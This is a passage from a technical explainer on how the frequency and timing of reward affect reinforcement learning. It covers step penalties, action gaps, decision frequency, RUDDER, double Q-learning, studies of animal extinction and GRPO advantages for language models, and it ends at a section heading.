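So the return with the penalty is always 20 times the return with the goal reward, minus 20. Switching to the penalty multiplies both the gaps between actions and the differences between states by 20, so each gap is still the same fraction of the total range of values.

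A goal reward of 20 would produce the same gaps as the penalty. But if the agent's estimates start at zero, the larger reward would not help it reach the goal for the first time.

### How much comes from the starting estimates?

The penalty also makes starting estimates of zero optimistic, because every move made before the goal has a true value below zero. This optimism makes even a greedy agent explore. With the goal reward, zero is instead lower than every true value on the chain.

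A penalty on every step can greatly reduce the time an agent takes to reach its goal. Suppose a greedy agent is in a corridor of 100 squares, with γ = 0.95 and a step size of 1, and moves left whenever its estimates are tied. With reward only at the goal and starting estimates of 0, it walks into the left-hand wall forever. With a penalty of 1 per step, it reaches the goal in 300 steps, compared with an average of 10,100 for an agent that moves at random. The penalty isn't necessary, though, because an agent with reward only at the goal also takes 300 steps if its estimates start at 1.

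On the 60-state chain, the match lasts throughout training. Multiplying every estimate learned from the goal reward by 20 and then subtracting 20 turns each Q-learning update into the update for the penalty, and turns a starting estimate of 1 into 0. Given the same random numbers, a greedy or ε-greedy agent would therefore make the same choices under the goal reward with starting estimates of 1 as under the penalty with starting estimates of 0. For such an agent, the penalty's entire advantage over the goal reward comes from the starting estimates. A softmax agent would behave differently, because the estimates are 20 times as spread out under the penalty, which makes its choices less random.

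Sowerby and colleagues describe their comparison as a replication of work by Sven Koenig and Reid Simmons, who had already identified both ways of helping the agent explore. Earlier researchers had concluded that an agent without prior knowledge could need exponentially many steps to find a goal. For example, an agent moving at random would need about 2.1 million steps on average to get through a corridor of 20 squares if every move left sent it back to the start. Koenig and Simmons proved in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (1996) that either penalising each action or changing the starting estimates is enough to avoid this exponential growth.

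Koenig and Simmons report in *Exploration with and without a Map* that, with the penalty, the number of steps needed to find the goal grows at most with the cube of the number of states when the effects of actions are not random. No method that starts without knowing what the actions do has a better worst case in general, but an agent that builds a map as it explores can be much faster in some tasks. In one example with 101 states, Q-learning can need 62,475 steps to find the goal, while an agent that builds a map needs at most 3,974. The penalty discourages the agent from repeating itself, but Q-learning still spends many steps crossing areas it has already explored.

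### Do larger gaps help without exploration?

One way to test the gap itself is to remove exploration. Van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019) did this in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, using a chain of 50 states with a different reward at each end. They repeatedly updated the values of both actions in every state and checked whether the resulting policy moved left everywhere, which was always the best policy.

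The method worked at every discount factor when each state had its own table entry. When neighbouring states shared parameters, performance dropped sharply below a certain discount factor, and this threshold was higher when more states shared each parameter. The shared parameters could still represent the correct values exactly, so the difficulty was in learning them.

Lower discount factors shrink the gaps between action values, which had been the usual explanation for why agents learn poorly with them. van Seijen and colleagues tested this by multiplying all the rewards by 100, which made the gaps 100 times as large but did not noticeably help. They also added rewards that raised every action value by exactly 100. Learning was not noticeably worse, even though the gaps were now much smaller relative to the values. Raising all the values can slow ordinary training by giving the most-tried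 actions a head start, but this experiment avoided that by updating both actions in every state on every sweep.

Their alternative explanation is that the gaps differ too much between states. On the 60-state chain with γ = 0.95, the gap next to the goal is about 38 times the gap at the left-hand end, whether the agent gets a goal reward or a step penalty. With γ = 0.5, it would be about 4 × 10¹⁷ times as large. A learning method that makes errors of similar size in every state might then rank actions well near the goal but be unable to rank them far from it.

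Learning the logarithm of each value can make the gaps between good and bad actions more equal across states. If the only reward is at the goal, a wrong move in the middle of the chain delays the reward by two steps, which multiplies the return by γ². The logarithms of the two returns therefore differ by the same amount wherever this happens. For tasks with both rewards and penalties, van Seijen and colleagues learn the logarithms of the two parts separately. Their method solved the 50-state chain at low discount factors where ordinary Q-learning had failed.

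A version for neural networks also performed well on 55 Atari games with a discount factor of 0.96 instead of the usual 0.99, but it did worse at much lower discount factors. In some tasks, the policy with the best discounted return earns a higher total score when the discount factor is lower, but van Seijen and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the only reason for the good results at 0.96. The chain experiments are more informative because they varied the size of the gaps directly, which had almost no effect.

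### Rewards for subgoals

More frequent reward can also help by reducing how far ahead the agent has to look. Sowerby and colleagues measure this with the "subjective discount", the smallest discount factor at which a reward scheme still makes the intended actions best. On the chain, they also required each intended action to be better than the alternative by at least 0.01. A low subjective discount means rewards in the near future are enough to identify the right action.

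The first test of this idea used a small grid with a goal and a lava pit, where the agent sometimes slipped sideways. Out of about 10 million random reward schemes, only around 5,000 made the intended policy the best one. Q-learning learned that policy much faster with some of these schemes than with others, and schemes with a low subjective discount reliably produced fast learning.

Sowerby and colleagues then wrote a program to choose rewards between −1 and 1 that make the smallest gap large and keep the subjective discount low. For the grid, it chose a step penalty of 0.0223 instead of the original 0.04, and a goal reward of 0.6119 instead of 1. The lava penalty stayed at 1. With the new rewards, the agent ranked the correct action first on 88,364 of 100,000 steps, compared with 83,666 under the original ones. The best results in the grid came from an intermediate subjective discount,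 not the lowest possible one.

The 60-state chain had a subgoal every three states, 19 in all. In one version, every subgoal had a reward of −0.7, a little better than the −1 for an ordinary step. In another, the program set a separate reward for each subgoal, and these rewards rose towards the goal.

| Reward on the chain | Subjective discount |
|---|---|
| −1 per step | 0.925 |
| −1 per step, +1 at the goal | 0.924 |
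| The same, with equal subgoal rewards | 0.951 |
| The same, with rising subgoal rewards | 0.823 |
| A separate reward for every state | 0.213 |

The agent learned more slowly with equal subgoal rewards than with none, even though it received seemingly useful signals 19 times on the way to the goal, because it could return to a subgoal and collect the better reward again. At the first subgoal, this reduces the gap in value between moving right and moving left to about 0.004, less than a tenth of the smallest gap without subgoals. If the subgoal reward were above about −0.69, the agent would do best by stepping back and forth next to the first subgoal forever.

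Rising rewards make going back less attractive, because each subgoal is worth more than the one before. They also partly offset the discounting of later rewards. The agent learned significantly faster with rising rewards than with equal ones.

In the last scheme, every state had its own reward. All the rewards before the goal were negative, so that the agent would not prefer collecting them to finishing. They could not rise by a large amount on each of 59 moves without going above 1, so they rose for a while, dropped and rose again. Sowerby and colleagues also tested a scheme with a reward in every state but a smallest gap close to zero, and it performed much worse.

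These comparisons are better evidence about gaps than the one between the goal reward and the step penalty. The agent receives a penalty on most steps in each subgoal scheme, so starting estimates of zero are probably optimistic in all of them. But the program's rewards are designed to both increase the gap and reduce the subjective discount, so the results can't show which change made the agent learn faster. They show that frequent reward helps only if it favours the right action over the alternatives, and that equal rewards for progress may not do so.

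### Making decisions more often

An agent may also receive reward more often because it makes more decisions per second. A robot that acts 100 times a second can react faster than one that acts once a second, so it should be able to do at least as well. But each action lasts for less time and has less effect on the return, which makes good and bad actions harder to tell apart.

For example, suppose an agent is two seconds away from a goal worth 1, and a reward loses 10% of its value for each second of delay. The agent can move towards the goal or away from it at the same speed. If it moves away for h seconds before turning back, it arrives 2h seconds later than if it had gone straight there. The gap in value between the two choices is therefore 0.9² × (1 − 0.9^(2h)).

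| Time between decisions, h | Discount factor per step | Action gap | Gap divided by h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.9 | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| 0.1 seconds | 0.9895 | 0.0169 | 0.169 |
| 0.01 seconds | 0.99895 | 0.0017 | 0.171 |

The value of the state is 0.81 in all three cases. Making decisions 100 times as often reduces the gap to about a ninetieth of its original size, even though the agent's task hasn't changed. The discount factor per step has to rise so that a second of delay always discounts a reward by the same factor. If it stayed at 0.9, an agent that acts every hundredth of a second would barely count rewards more than half a second away.

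Multiplying the rewards would not solve this problem, because it would increase the differences between states as much as the differences between actions. A network would still have to learn the large differences between states accurately enough to detect the much smaller differences between actions.

Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, proved that the problem is general in tasks where the state and its value change smoothly. If the agent receives reward at a rate r(s,a) per second, then

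Q(s,a) = r(s,a) h + γ^h V(s′)

where γ is now the discount factor per second. As h shrinks, the reward from one step approaches zero and the new state s′ approaches the old one. Every action value therefore approaches V(s), and the differences between them shrink in proportion to h. With no time at all between decisions, the action values would all be the same and would contain no information about which action is best.

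Ravi (2017) calls this the disappearing reinforcements problem in *Reinforcement Learning Across Timescales* and reports that it occurs whatever kind of function the agent uses to estimate its values. Most control theory methods, by contrast, perform better when they can act more often.

Baird had described the problem in 1993 and proposed a solution called advantage updating. Instead of learning Q directly, the agent learns the value of the state and a rescaled advantage:

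A(s,a) = (Q(s,a) − V(s)) / h

Dividing by h keeps the differences between actions at a useful size, as the last column of the table suggests, and doesn't change how the actions rank. Dueling networks also separate the value of a state from the advantages of its actions, but they don't divide by h, so their advantages still shrink.

Tallec and colleagues adapted Baird's method to neural networks. One network learns V, another learns A, and the agent combines them as V + hA. To make this split unique, they subtract the second network's output for the best action from its outputs for all actions, so the best action always has an advantage of 0.

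The algorithm's step sizes must also shrink in proportion to h. If they shrink more slowly, the network's parameters can grow without limit in an arbitrarily short time, and if they shrink faster, the network stops learning as h approaches zero.

Exploration needs a change too, because very brief random actions largely cancel out. Suppose an ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 moves along a line at one metre per second. After a second, it is typically about 0.44 metres from its average position if it decides once a second, but only about 0.04 metres if it decides 100 times a second. Tallec and colleagues instead use noise that changes gradually, so the agent tries something different for long enough to see its effect.

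They compared their method with DDPG, a standard algorithm related to Q-learning, on five simulated control tasks, running each setting five times. Their method performed reasonably well at every decision frequency on three of the tasks: swinging up a pendulum, walking on two legs and walking on four. As decisions became more frequent, DDPG performed worse on the four-legged walker and HalfCheetah, and more erratically on the pendulum.

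The other two tasks gave less support to the new method. In Cartpole, the results were too noisy to interpret, and in HalfCheetah, the new method's performance also seemed to depend on the decision frequency. HalfCheetah agents can learn to move on their heads or backs, and Tallec and colleagues suggest that switching between these ways of moving makes the values change abruptly, which their proof assumes doesn't happen.

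### When the return is random

Some agents learn the whole distribution of possible returns instead of only the average, which lets them avoid risky actions, for example. Frequent decisions are a problem for these agents too, because Wiltzer and colleagues proved that the distributions for different actions also become identical as h, the time between decisions, shrinks. The differences between distributions can shrink as slowly as √h, while the differences between averages shrink in proportion to h. This is because random movements partly cancel out over time, so their typical size over a period of length h is proportional to √h.

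This makes the differences difficult to rescale. Suppose h falls from 1 to 0.01. The average effect of an action becomes about 100 times smaller, while the random variation becomes only 10 times smaller. Dividing by h restores the average but makes the random variation 10 times as large as at h = 1. Dividing by √h restores the random variation but leaves the average 10 times smaller.

Wiltzer and colleagues extended the advantage to whole distributions of returns and called the result the superiority. It compares each percentile of the returns after an action with the same percentile under the agent's usual policy. They tested several ways of rescaling it in simulated option trading, using 10 sets of market conditions based on different stocks, with 10 runs for each.

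The version that divides by √h earned more than all the others at every decision frequency except the two lowest, where it came close to the best. It also outperformed Tallec and colleagues' method and a standard algorithm that learns distributions without rescaling them. At 35 decisions per second, the standard algorithm had difficulty distinguishing an action that ended the episode with a return of 0 from the better alternative, while the rescaled version ranked them correctly. The rescaled version also did better when agents were trained to avoid risk.

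Wiltzer and colleagues also tried combining the two kinds of rescaling, so that neither the average nor the random variation would shrink. The combined method performed inconsistently and sometimes poorly, much like the methods that divide only by h. In these tests, learning a small average difference with moderate noise was easier than learning a larger one with much more noise.

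## What do delayed and irregular rewards do to learned values?

Discounting lowers the learned value of a delayed reward, however long the agent trains. An agent that updates its estimates one step at a time also takes longer to learn about a delayed reward, but this effect fades with training.

For example, suppose an agent follows the same path in every episode and receives a reward of 1 at the end. Its value estimates start at zero, its step size is 0.1 and γ = 0.99.

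| Steps before the rewarded action | True value | Episodes until the estimate reaches half the true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7 |
| 10 | 0.904 | 107 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 1,007 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 10,007 |

With γ = 1, every true value would be 1, but the last column would stay the same.

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) proved in *RUDDER* that the first update an action receives shrinks exponentially with its distance from the reward. With a step size of 0.1 and no discounting, the estimate for an action ten steps before the rewarded one stays at zero for ten episodes and then rises by one hundred-billionth of the reward. They conclude that the number of updates an agent needs grows exponentially with the delay. This overestimates the number for a fixed path and a constant step size, because later updates are much larger than the first. Under those conditions, ten times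 the delay takes about ten times as many episodes, as the table shows. Learning is slower if the path varies, because each episode then updates only some of the states that lead to the reward.

Discounting can also change which action is best. In the final 2019 version of their paper, Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe a 20-move grid task. An agent that moves up and then right loses 50 on the second move but earns 150 at the end. An agent that does anything else earns 50 on the second move and nothing afterwards. Without discounting, the returns are 100 and 50. But the 150 comes 18 steps after the 50, so with a discount factor below about 0.978, taking the 50 gives the higher discounted return.

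### Sending a reward back more than one step

Monte Carlo methods avoid the slow, step-by-step spread of information by waiting until the episode ends and then moving each estimate towards the return that followed. A single episode therefore updates the estimate for every action taken in it, however late the reward came.

The drawback is noise, because the return includes every reward that comes after the action, whether or not the action caused it. Suppose an action adds 1 to the return and is followed by 100 unrelated rewards, each +1 or −1 at random. Their sum has a standard deviation of 10, so even the average of 100 tries has a typical error of 1, as large as the effect of the action.

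Eligibility traces are a compromise between the two methods. The agent keeps a second number, the trace, for each entry in its table. The trace is 1 when the agent has just used the entry, and the agent multiplies it by γλ on every later step, where λ is a number from 0 to 1. Whenever a reward differs from what the agent estimated, every entry changes at once, in proportion to its trace:

change in Q(s,a) = α × error × trace of (s,a)

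In the three-square corridor, the first success with ordinary Q-learning changed only the entry for square 3. With λ = 0.9 and the same settings, the entry for square 2 also rises to 0.405 and the entry for square 1 to 0.328. Setting λ to 0 gives the one-step method, and setting it to 1 gives something close to a Monte Carlo method.

However, traces assign credit by how recent a step is, regardless of whether it caused the reward. A useless step just before the reward therefore gets more credit than a decisive move made much earlier. Traces also fade exponentially. In the Atari game Bowling, the points arrive about 200 frames after the first relevant action, which is 50 decisions for an agent that acts on every fourth frame. With λ = 0.9 and no discounting, the trace of that first action has fallen to about 0.5% of its initial value by then. Raising λ would preserve more of the trace but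 also make the updates noisier.

### Moving the reward to the step that caused it

RUDDER (Arjona-Medina et al.) changes the timing of the reward. It trains a network to predict an episode's total reward from what has happened so far. The reward for each step is then the change in that prediction.

Suppose an agent picks up a key early in half of its episodes. With the key, it earns 10 at the end 80% of the time, and without the key it earns nothing. A perfect predictor would predict 4 at the start, then 8 or 0 depending on whether the agent picks up the key, and finally the actual reward.

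| Episode | First step | Key | End | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks up key, succeeds | 4 | +4 | +2 | 10 |
| Picks up key, fails | 4 | +4 | −8 | 0 |
| Misses key | 4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |

After the agent picks up the key, its remaining rewards average zero (0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 8), so it can learn the key's value from the reward on that step alone. The reward for picking up the key is 8 higher than the reward for missing it, the same as the difference in expected return under the original reward. Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that if the predictions are perfect, the advantages of all actions stay the same and no action has any delayed effect on reward.

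RUDDER's predictions are imperfect, so it adds any remaining difference to the reward at the end of the episode. Each episode's total reward then matches the original, so the best policy doesn't change even if the predictor assigns credit badly. This guarantee requires γ = 1, because moving a reward earlier would otherwise increase its discounted value.

The last few frames often reveal the result. In Bowling, a network can predict the score from the fallen pins without using information about the throw, and would then assign the credit to the wrong moment. RUDDER reduces this problem by giving the network the differences between consecutive frames as well as the current frame. The network is an LSTM, which can store information as it processes a sequence. Its prediction tends to stay the same until something important happens, so most steps receive little or no reward.

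Arjona-Medina and colleagues first tested RUDDER on small tasks with different delays. In one, an agent on a 31-by-31 grid had to defuse a bomb before running away. Defusing it gave a 50% chance of a reward of 1,000 at the end, but the agent received a small penalty for every step towards the bomb and a small reward for every step away from it. Over 100 trials at each delay, RUDDER learned significantly faster than both Monte Carlo methods and Q-learning with eligibility traces, and its lead appeared to grow exponentially with the delay.

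They then added RUDDER to PPO, a widely used policy gradient method, and trained it on 52 Atari games. These are the average scores, over three training runs, in four games they selected because their rewards are delayed.

| Game | Delay in frames | PPO | PPO with RUDDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 200 | 56 | 192 |
| Solaris | 122 | 616 | 1,827 |
| Venture | 150 | 820 | 1,350 |
| Seaquest | 272 | 1,616 | 4,770 |

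In Bowling, the redistributed reward went mainly to the actions that steered the ball. RUDDER's score of 192 is above the human score of about 161 that Arjona-Medina and colleagues gave in the first version of the paper. The benefit was much smaller across all 52 games, with RUDDER scoring higher in 29 and ordinary PPO in 23, as expected if the method mainly helps with delay. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that the method may not be worth the extra training when rewards are prompt, that it has difficulty with extremely long sequences and that it can create misleading rewards.

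Later methods split up the return more simply. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one that divides it equally among an episode's steps. This can still help, because actions that occur more often in successful episodes receive larger shares on average. Another method trains a network to give each step a reward so that the rewards add up to the return, and a third does the same with a random selection of steps to save computation. The problem they address also arises when people give rewards a few seconds late, or when a language model receives a single reward for a long answer.

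### A sure reward and a gamble

Irregular reward does not necessarily change an action's value. An action that always earns 1 and an action with a one-in-ten chance of earning 10 have the same average reward. A standard learner moves its estimate part of the way towards each reward it receives, so both estimates will average 1.

With a constant step size, the estimate for the gamble never settles down. The gamble's reward has a variance of 0.1 × 10² − 1² = 9. According to a formula in Arjona-Medina and colleagues' first version, the variance of the estimate after many updates is

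α × 9 / (2 − α)

which is about 0.47 for α = 0.1. The estimate therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.69 around its average of 1. Reducing the step size to 0.01 would lower this to about 0.21, but the agent would then take about ten times as long to notice a change in the odds.

These fluctuations can make an agent avoid a gamble that is as good as the alternative or better. Suppose a greedy agent has correct estimates of 1 for both actions and tries the gamble. It has a 90% chance of earning nothing, in which case its estimate for the gamble falls to 0.9. The agent then takes the sure reward every time, and the estimate stays too low because it never tries the gamble again. If the gamble paid 12 instead of 10, it would be worth 1.2 on average, but two losses in a row would lower the estimate to 0.97, and the agent would again switch to the sure reward. An agent that sometimes explores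 would eventually correct the mistake.

### When noise makes values too high

Noise in rewards can also have the opposite effect and make an agent overvalue irregular rewards, because the maximum of noisy estimates is biased upward.

Suppose a state offers ten actions, each with a one-in-ten chance of a reward of 10, and the agent estimates each action's value by averaging 20 tries. Every action is worth 1, but the highest of the ten estimates will be about 2.1 on average. If every action always gave a reward of 1, the highest estimate would be 1. An agent that values the state by its highest estimate will therefore tend to enter it rather than take a sure reward of 1.5, even though the sure reward is better. Trying each action more often would shrink the error.

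Double Q-learning, which Hado van Hasselt introduced in 2010, reduces the bias by keeping two tables of estimates, A and B. On each step, the agent tosses a coin to decide which table to update. If it picks A, it uses A to choose the best next action but takes that action's value from B:

Q_A(s,a) ← Q_A(s,a) + α [ r + γ Q_B(s′,a*) − Q_A(s,a) ]

where a* is the action with the highest value in A for the new state s′. When it picks B, the two tables swap roles.

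This works because the tables learn from different experiences. If table A overrates an action because of a few lucky wins, the tries behind table B were probably not as lucky. In the ten-action example, with 20 separate tries per action for each table, the agent would pass back an average value of 1 instead of 2.1. Double Q-learning can also make the average value too low when one action is better than the rest, because table A will sometimes choose the wrong action and the agent will then use table B's value for it.

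### When an agent needs to count

A reward that looks irregular to an agent may follow a simple rule. Suppose a lever gives a reward of 10 on every tenth press. If the agent's state does not include the number of presses since the last reward, the lever looks the same as one that gives 10 with a one-in-ten chance on each press, and the agent's estimate again averages 1.

The estimate is also highest when the next reward is furthest away and lowest when it is closest. With α = 0.1, and updates that use only the reward for each press, it settles into a cycle. It peaks at about 1.54 just after a reward, when the next one is ten presses away, then falls by 10% with each unrewarded press, to about 0.59 just before the next rewarded press.

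Counting presses would let the agent earn more reward. Suppose a button beside the lever pays a sure 2 per press. The button is usually the better choice, but if the agent finds the lever after someone else has pressed it six times, four more presses will earn 10, compared with 8 from the button. Only an agent that counts can learn to finish the sequence and then switch to the button, because an agent that doesn't count has a single value for the lever. If each press instead had an independent one-in-ten chance of paying, counting would be useless, because earlier presses wouldn't help predict whether the next one pays.

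The same requirement applies to any late reward that depends on earlier actions. Arjona-Medina and colleagues point out that the agent cannot predict such a reward from the final state alone unless that state stores what those actions contributed.

### Schedules of reinforcement

Psychologists began studying irregular rewards in animals long before computers could learn from them. They use the term "schedule of reinforcement" for the rule that determines which responses earn a reward.

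| Schedule | When a reward comes |
|---|---|
| Continuous | After every response |
| Fixed ratio | After every nth response |
| Variable ratio | After a number of responses that varies around an average |
| Fixed interval | After the first response once a set time has passed |
| Variable interval | After the first response once a varying time has passed |

Every schedule in the table except the continuous one is partial reinforcement. Slot machines are close to a variable-ratio schedule. Animals on a fixed-ratio schedule typically pause after each reward and then respond quickly until the next. The cycle in the lever estimate would suggest the reverse. The animals seem to use some information about how far away the next reward is.

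Extinction is the decline of a learned response after rewards stop. Animals and people often keep responding for longer if they were previously rewarded only some of the time. Lloyd Humphreys described this in 1939, and psychologists call it the partial reinforcement extinction effect.

The simple update rule predicts the opposite. If one animal has earned a reward of 1 on every trial and another has earned it on half of its trials, their estimates are about 1 and 0.5. With α = 0.1, each unrewarded trial then reduces the estimate by 10%, so the first estimate takes 22 trials to fall below 0.1 and the second takes 16. If the second animal's rewards were twice as large, both estimates would start at about 1 and fall at the same rate. So if the learner keeps just one average, neither the larger average from more frequent reward nor the irregularity of reward can explain the effect.

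### Why might irregular reward make a response last longer?

One explanation is that the end of irregular rewards is harder to notice. If every response has earned a reward, one unrewarded response shows that something has changed. If each response has had a 50% chance of reward, five unrewarded responses in a row would still have a 3% chance of happening under the old schedule.

Redish and colleagues (2007) argue in *Reconciling reinforcement learning models with behavioral extinction and renewal* that extinction cannot consist only of unlearning, because a response can return quickly afterwards. Their model adds a process for identifying which situation the animal is in. When rewards stop, the animal can recognise a new situation and learn new values for it, while the old values remain stored. An animal used to irregular reward would take longer to recognise the change, and would keep using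 the old values until it did.

In other theories, failure itself plays a role in learning. In Abram Amsel's frustration theory, an animal on a partial schedule sometimes earns a reward just after a frustrating failure, so it learns to keep responding when frustrated. In E. J. Capaldi's sequential theory, it learns to keep responding when it remembers the failure. An animal that is rewarded every time has no chance to learn either association.

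Hochman and Erev (2013), in *The partial-reinforcement extinction effect and the contingent-sampling hypothesis*, propose a model in which people choose the option that worked best in similar past situations. The model fitted their data best when "similar" situations were those that followed the same sequence of four outcomes.

A standard value learner can also show the effect if its state includes the last four outcomes. Suppose it estimates only the next reward, all its estimates start at 0 and it stops responding when the estimate for its current state is below 0.1. After continuous reward, it has a high estimate for "four successes". The first failure puts it in a state it has never visited, where the estimate is still 0, so it stops. After training with rewards on half of the trials, it has seen every sequence of four outcomes, including four failures, and its estimate for each is about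 0.5. When rewards stop, it soon reaches "four failures" and needs another 16 trials there before its estimate falls below 0.1. The learning rule is the same one that predicted the opposite result, so the difference comes entirely from including past outcomes in the state.

Experiments have made it difficult to settle on one explanation. *Inhibitory Stimulus–Response Associations Influence the Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect* (Seitz, Stolyarova and Blaisdell, 2024) discusses a 1999 experiment in which Robert Rescorla trained each pigeon on both schedules, using different cues in the same session. The pigeons still kept responding longer to the partially rewarded cue. Because the trials were mixed together, if frustration or a memory of recent failure kept the pigeons responding, it should have done so for both cues.

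Seitz and colleagues suggest that animals learn separate tendencies to respond and to hold back. Each failure strengthens the tendency to hold back, but by less than the one before. This tendency starts from zero after continuous reward, so it grows quickly once rewards stop. After partial reward, it is already fairly strong, so further failures add little.

To test this, they trained pigeons to peck a key when they saw certain coloured rectangles. Pecking earned a reward on every trial with some colours and on 25% of trials with two others. For one of the 25% colours, the key was missing on every unrewarded trial, so the birds saw the colour without a reward but never had a peck go unrewarded. The partial reinforcement extinction effect appeared only with the other 25% colour, for which the key was always present.

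This is good evidence that unrewarded responses matter, not just a low rate of reward. Harris, Kwok and Gottlieb, in *The Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect Depends on Learning About Nonreinforced Trials*, also attribute the effect to learning about unrewarded trials rather than to the overall rate. But Seitz and colleagues' model wrongly predicts that, with enough training, animals will stop responding to a partially rewarded cue while the rewards continue.

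### When the effect shrinks or reverses

Irregular reward often makes people less likely to perform the rewarded behaviour while the rewards last. Hochman and Erev describe a field study in which tree planters were less productive with partial rewards than with continuous ones. Other studies found that partial rewards could be less effective even when they paid more on average.

In Hochman and Erev's first experiment, 24 students repeatedly chose between two buttons. The partial rewards were larger, so that both schedules paid the same in total. The students who had received partial rewards chose the promoted button more often after the rewards stopped. But this benefit was much smaller than the loss during training, when partial rewards made them choose it less often.

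The second experiment varied how attractive the other button was. Partial rewards reduced the total number of times people chose the promoted button when the alternative was relatively attractive, but increased it when the alternative was unattractive. Whether irregular reward makes a behaviour more persistent overall therefore depends partly on what else a person could do.

Irregular rewards normally make behaviour persist longer after the rewards stop, but this effect can reverse. Lowe, Almér and colleagues (2017), in *Affective–associative two-process theory*, report that studies comparing separate groups usually find longer persistence after irregular rewards, while studies that train each subject with both regular and irregular rewards have found both the normal effect and its reverse. They built a model to explain two such experiments.

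In one experiment, rats heard one of two sounds and had to press a different lever for each. Correct presses earned food every time for one sound and half the time for the other. After the food stopped, the rats showed the usual effect, in which the less reliably rewarded response lasts longer. In another experiment, people saw one of two colours but had to follow the same rule for both, pressing buttons in the reverse order of a sequence on the screen. This time, the more reliably rewarded response lasted longer.

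Lowe and colleagues think the results differed because the first experiment had two correct responses and the second had only one. During training, the rats came to expect that the less reliable sound might bring no food, and this expectation became a cue for that sound's lever. When all the food stopped, the rats expected none after either sound, which pushed them towards that lever after both sounds, although it was correct only for the less reliable one. In the second experiment, the same response was correct for both colours, so expecting no reward could not favour one colour over the other in this way.

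Irregular reward often makes learned behavior more persistent in animals and people, but not always. In *No effect of partial reinforcement on fear extinction learning and memory*, Cazares found that pairing a cue with an unpleasant event only some of the time made no difference to how mice unlearned their fear of the cue.

### Do people learn averages or totals?

People can prefer an option that has given them more total reward over one that gives more on average. In *A Case of Divergent Predictions Made by Delta and Decay Rule Learning*, Worthy, Otto and colleagues trained people on two separate choices. In one, option A gave a reward 65% of the time and option B 35%. In the other, option C gave a reward 75% of the time and option D 25%. People faced the first choice twice as often as the second, then chose between new pairs such as A and C.

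C has the better average, so a standard learner should prefer it, but A had usually produced more rewards in total. For example, someone who always chose the better option in 100 trials with A and B and 50 trials with C and D would have received about 65 rewards from A and 37.5 from C. The results were closer to a preference for A.

The two models they compared differ only in how they update the value of each option. The delta rule, like Q-learning, moves an estimate towards each new reward, so it learns the average reward. The decay rule adds each reward to a running total and shrinks the totals for all options on every trial. If the totals shrink by 10% per trial and people always choose the better option, the total for A will average about 4.3 and the total for C about 2.5.

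The delta rule could also produce the same preference if learning is slow. With a step size of 0.02 and starting estimates of 0, the estimate would be about 0.56 for A after 100 trials and about 0.48 for C after 50. With a step size of 0.1, both estimates would be close to the true averages, and C's would be higher. A later study, *Learning reward frequency over reward probability* (Don, Otto and colleagues, 2019), found that models based on cumulative reward explained people's choices best overall.

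Habit may also contribute, since people who see A more often get more practice choosing it. Don and Worthy (2022), in *Frequency effects in action versus value learning*, tested this by showing each option on its own during training, so people had no choices to practise. The preference for A became weaker but did not disappear. People's ratings of how likely each option was to give a reward followed the same pattern as their choices, so practice choosing an option may also affect how good people think it is.

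*The Rational Irrational* reports that people who chose more accurately during training were more biased towards the frequently rewarded option when the alternative was more valuable, so the bias does not seem to be just a sign of poor learning.

### Timing in animals and in models of people

The time between rewards can also change how much an animal learns from each one. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) examines this in mice learning to associate a cue with a reward. According to PsyPost's *Neuroscientists just upended our understanding of Pavlovian learning*, mice rewarded every 600 seconds needed about a tenth as many trials to learn as mice rewarded every 60 seconds. The two groups therefore learned about equally fast per hour, although one received ten times as many rewards. The mice's dopamine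 responses to the cue followed the same pattern. With a fixed step size, Q-learning would need the same number of trials in both cases, so it would learn faster per hour when rewards were more frequent.

Researchers who use reinforcement learning to model people also have to decide when the simulated learner receives its reward. In *When, What, and How Much to Reward in Reinforcement Learning-Based Models*, Janssen and Gray (2012) used a task with 36 state-action pairs, where every intermediate state represented partial progress. They varied when the reward came (such as after each subtask or at the end of a trial), what it measured (such as speed or accuracy) and how finely its size was graded. All three affected what the model learned, but timing had the strongest effect. A model can therefore fail to match human behaviour because its rewards come at the wrong moments, even if people do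 learn by the rule being tested.

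## How does the frequency of success shape the training of language models?

Many language models learn to solve mathematics and programming problems from verifiable rewards. An automatic check computes the reward, for example by comparing the model's final answer with a known one or by running tests on its code. The model usually gets 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the frequency of reward is its success rate. That rate determines which problems change the model and how strongly each answer changes it.

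### Comparing each answer with its group

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which became a standard method for this kind of training. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and each answer's advantage is

A = (r − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. GRPO uses the group's average reward as the baseline, so it does not need the second network that PPO trains to estimate one, which is typically about as large as the model.

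Subtracting the average removes the level of the rewards, as any baseline does. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes their scale, so a reward of 100 for each correct answer would produce the same updates as a reward of 1. The rewards therefore affect the updates only through how the successes and failures are divided within the group.

If a fraction p of the answers are correct, the average reward is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). The advantage is then √((1 − p)/p) for a correct answer and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a wrong one.

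| Success rate | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | −0.33 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.33 | −3 | 0.3 |

Rare outcomes get large advantages, positive for successes and negative for failures. The positive and negative advantages are always equal in total size, so at a success rate of 10%, one correct answer counts for as much as nine wrong ones combined.

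Large advantages for rare answers do not mean that the whole group has a large effect. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that with rewards of 0 and 1, the first update from a group is

update = σ × (average direction for correct answers − average direction for wrong answers)

where σ is the standard deviation and an answer's direction is the change in the model's parameters that would make that answer more likely. Other things being equal, the update is therefore largest when half the answers are correct.

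### Groups that change nothing

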